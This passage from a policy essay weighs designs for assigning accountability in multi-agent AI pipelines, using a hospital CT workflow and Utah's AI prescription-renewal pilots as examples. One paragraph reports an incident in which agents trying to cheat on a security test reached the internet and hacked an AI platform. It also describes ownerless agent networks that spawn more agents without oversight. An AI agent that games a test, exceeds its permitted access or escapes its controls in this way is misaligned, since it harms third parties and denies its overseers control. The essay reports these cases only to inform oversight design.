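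| | Has an accountable owner | Has no accountable owner |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | "Pomeranian", such as a city's chatbot for businesses | "Fox", such as an open-source model that thousands of developers have copied and modified |
| Higher risk | "Pit bull", such as a system that helps prioritise emergency patients | "Wolf", such as a network of agents that earn money and create more agents without meaningful human oversight |

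The CT pipeline would be classed as a "pit bull", so it would need close regulation, and the trust and its suppliers could be liable for the harm it caused. Adding sub-agents wouldn't change this, because the owner is responsible for them too. If the vendor had built the pipeline on a freely copied model, the model itself might be classed as a "fox". Its creator would then be liable only for intentionally sharing a malicious model or for extreme carelessness, and the trust and the vendor would be responsible for any other harm.

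The categories are less clear when an owner loses control. Farrar describes one version of the wolf scenario, a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, trying to cheat on a security test, reached the internet and hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face. But those agents had an obvious owner, and treating them as ownerless would let the company escape its duties just when its controls had failed. A law that places duties on organisations would therefore be safer if it assigned them based on who released the agents rather than who could still restrain them.

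This design handles new agents well and puts the duty on the party that can pay for better controls. Its weakness, which Grenfell exposed, is that each organisation may leave the checking to another. A trust could have a policy on checking earlier scans even though nobody checked this patient's. Singapore's framework is addressed to organisations but still includes human accountability as a separate step.

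### Software in the role

The last design would replace Dr Okafor's name with the checking agent's own name and version number. A bill in the US Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would do something similar for prescriptions. Under federal law, pharmacies may dispense certain drugs only if a practitioner "licensed by law" has prescribed them. According to PolicySoup's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, the bill would let AI count as such a practitioner if a state statute authorises it to prescribe and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved, cleared or authorised it.

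Representative David Schweikert introduced the bill on 7 January 2025, and Congress Docket records no action after that day. In July 2026 it was still with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027.

Utah went ahead without the bill. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can make agreements that adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product "for a limited, supervised period", according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. In January 2026 the office made a 12-month agreement with the company Doctronic to automate renewals of prescriptions that a licensed provider had already written. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* reports that the state made exceptions to its laws on professional licensing, scope of practice and telehealth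 prescribing, among others.

In the system Medical Economics (2026) describes, a chatbot asks the patient about symptoms, side effects and other medicines. The software then checks for warning signs and decides whether to renew the prescription. It refers uncertain cases to a clinician. Physicians must review its first 250 decisions in each class of drug. After that, it may send renewals in that class to a pharmacy by itself.

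The state's medical licensing board learned of the agreement only after the parties had made it. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter in April objecting to the pilot. Medical Economics reported that the board demanded an immediate shutdown, but officials kept the program running. The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence showed they were safe and effective, with physician oversight and accountability.

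So far, the Doctronic pilot has tested the software as an adviser more than as the holder of the role. The Utah office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents about three months in, when a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request. In May, with the pilot still in its first phase, the company published its first five months of results. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations.

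So for every 100 requests, the AI recommended about six renewals that the reviewing physician would not have made. These were not necessarily mistakes. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, states that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. But the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has started an independent evaluation.

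A newer pilot is designed to go further. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Nolla Health's software may issue first prescriptions for acne creams and other topical treatments. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the software issues prescriptions without prior approval and a physician reviews them daily. In the third stage, physicians review only a weekly sample. The software can choose only from treatments approved in advance, so its role resembles that of an operator applying a consultant's guidelines, but no human holds that role.

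Neither pilot has settled whether software can lawfully hold the role. Law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system needed FDA review. The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions, though the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah's program.

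Utah also separates the role from liability. Its agreement with another company, Legion Health, waived some licensing enforcement but no legal remedies for harmed patients, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The health law professor Michelle Mello says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have yet to work out who would pay. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. The software may therefore perform a practitioner's task while the company, its insurer or a physician bears the liability.

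In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues offer a reason to go further and give software obligations of its own. They treat legal personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that lawmakers can take apart, so an AI system could be open to sanctions without having a vote. Their best precedent is maritime law, which lets a claimant sue a ship itself. A court can seize and sell the ship if its owners, who may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies, don't appear. They imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and causes harm years after its owner has died. A court could seize the agent's money or "arrest" its software.

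The argument is strong for an agent like that, because there may be nobody else to pursue. It is much weaker for the CT pipeline, which has no money of its own, and where a claimant could pursue the hospital or the vendor. A ship is also valuable and hard to duplicate, whereas the vendor could replace an "arrested" checking agent with a copy. A court would seize the software only after the harm, so the threat of seizure would protect the patient only if it changed how someone designed or used the pipeline.

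### How the designs compare

| Design | Does every step have a holder? | Can the holder act? | Does it survive agents created during a run? | What does it cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person for every step | Only the steps on the list | Yes, with enough time and access | No | About 40 hours of checking a day at 30 seconds a step |
| One person for the whole pipeline | Yes, the same person | On the system, but rarely on one patient's case | Yes, though the lead's burden grows | A senior post and staff to test the agents |
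| People at boundaries | No | Yes, on whatever reaches them | Yes, if the software detects every boundary | About 10 hours a day for three 30-second checks per patient, plus time to read the scans |
| Duties on organisations | Yes, if law or contracts divide the work completely | They can pay for controls, but may have nobody judging the case | Yes, though another company's agent may need a new contract | Testing, insurance and compensation |
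| Software in the role | Only where the law allows it | It can do the task, but can't pay compensation | Only if the approval covers the new agents | Little staff time per patient, but approval and monitoring |

The software design is flexible, but it may not cover new agents. If a regulator has approved one product for one task, the approval may not extend to a sub-agent that the product creates later.

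The designs can also be combined. A lead can decide where the boundaries go, for example, and an organisation can owe compensation whether or not it has named anyone.

### Naming people for kinds of step

The first design might still work with agents created during a run if the trust assigned people to kinds of step. Dr Patel would answer for anything that searches or summarises the record for a request, Tom Ellis for anything that affects the dose, and Dr Novak for anything that interprets the images. The agent that translated the Polish letter would then be Dr Patel's responsibility from the moment it started. British radiation law also already lets an employer entitle an operator for a type of task without listing each occasion.

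Someone or something still has to decide which kind a new agent belongs to. If the orchestrator labels the agent, software is choosing the duty-holder, and a wrong label would give the duty to the wrong person. Permissions are a better guide if they narrow at each handoff. A sub-agent of the drafting agent could then read the record but never access the scanner, so Dr Patel would remain its duty-holder. The trust could block any new agent whose permissions fitted no kind, or more than one, until a person had classified it.

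That would give every new agent a duty-holder, but the duty-holder would have no more time to check the agents' work and would see no more of it. The drafting agent might use two sub-agents for one patient and thirty for the next, and Dr Patel would see one tidy request either way. The trust would need to limit the number of sub-agents, or show Dr Patel which documents the sub-agents hadn't opened.

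Problems can also arise when one kind of step depends on another. Suppose the interpretation agent relies on the drafting agent's summary to decide whether a nodule is new. Dr Novak answers for the interpretation and Dr Patel for the summary, and each could assume that the other had looked for earlier scans. The trust could have the pipeline's lead approve such combinations, as a certified employee does for trading algorithms, and prevent the orchestrator from making unapproved ones.
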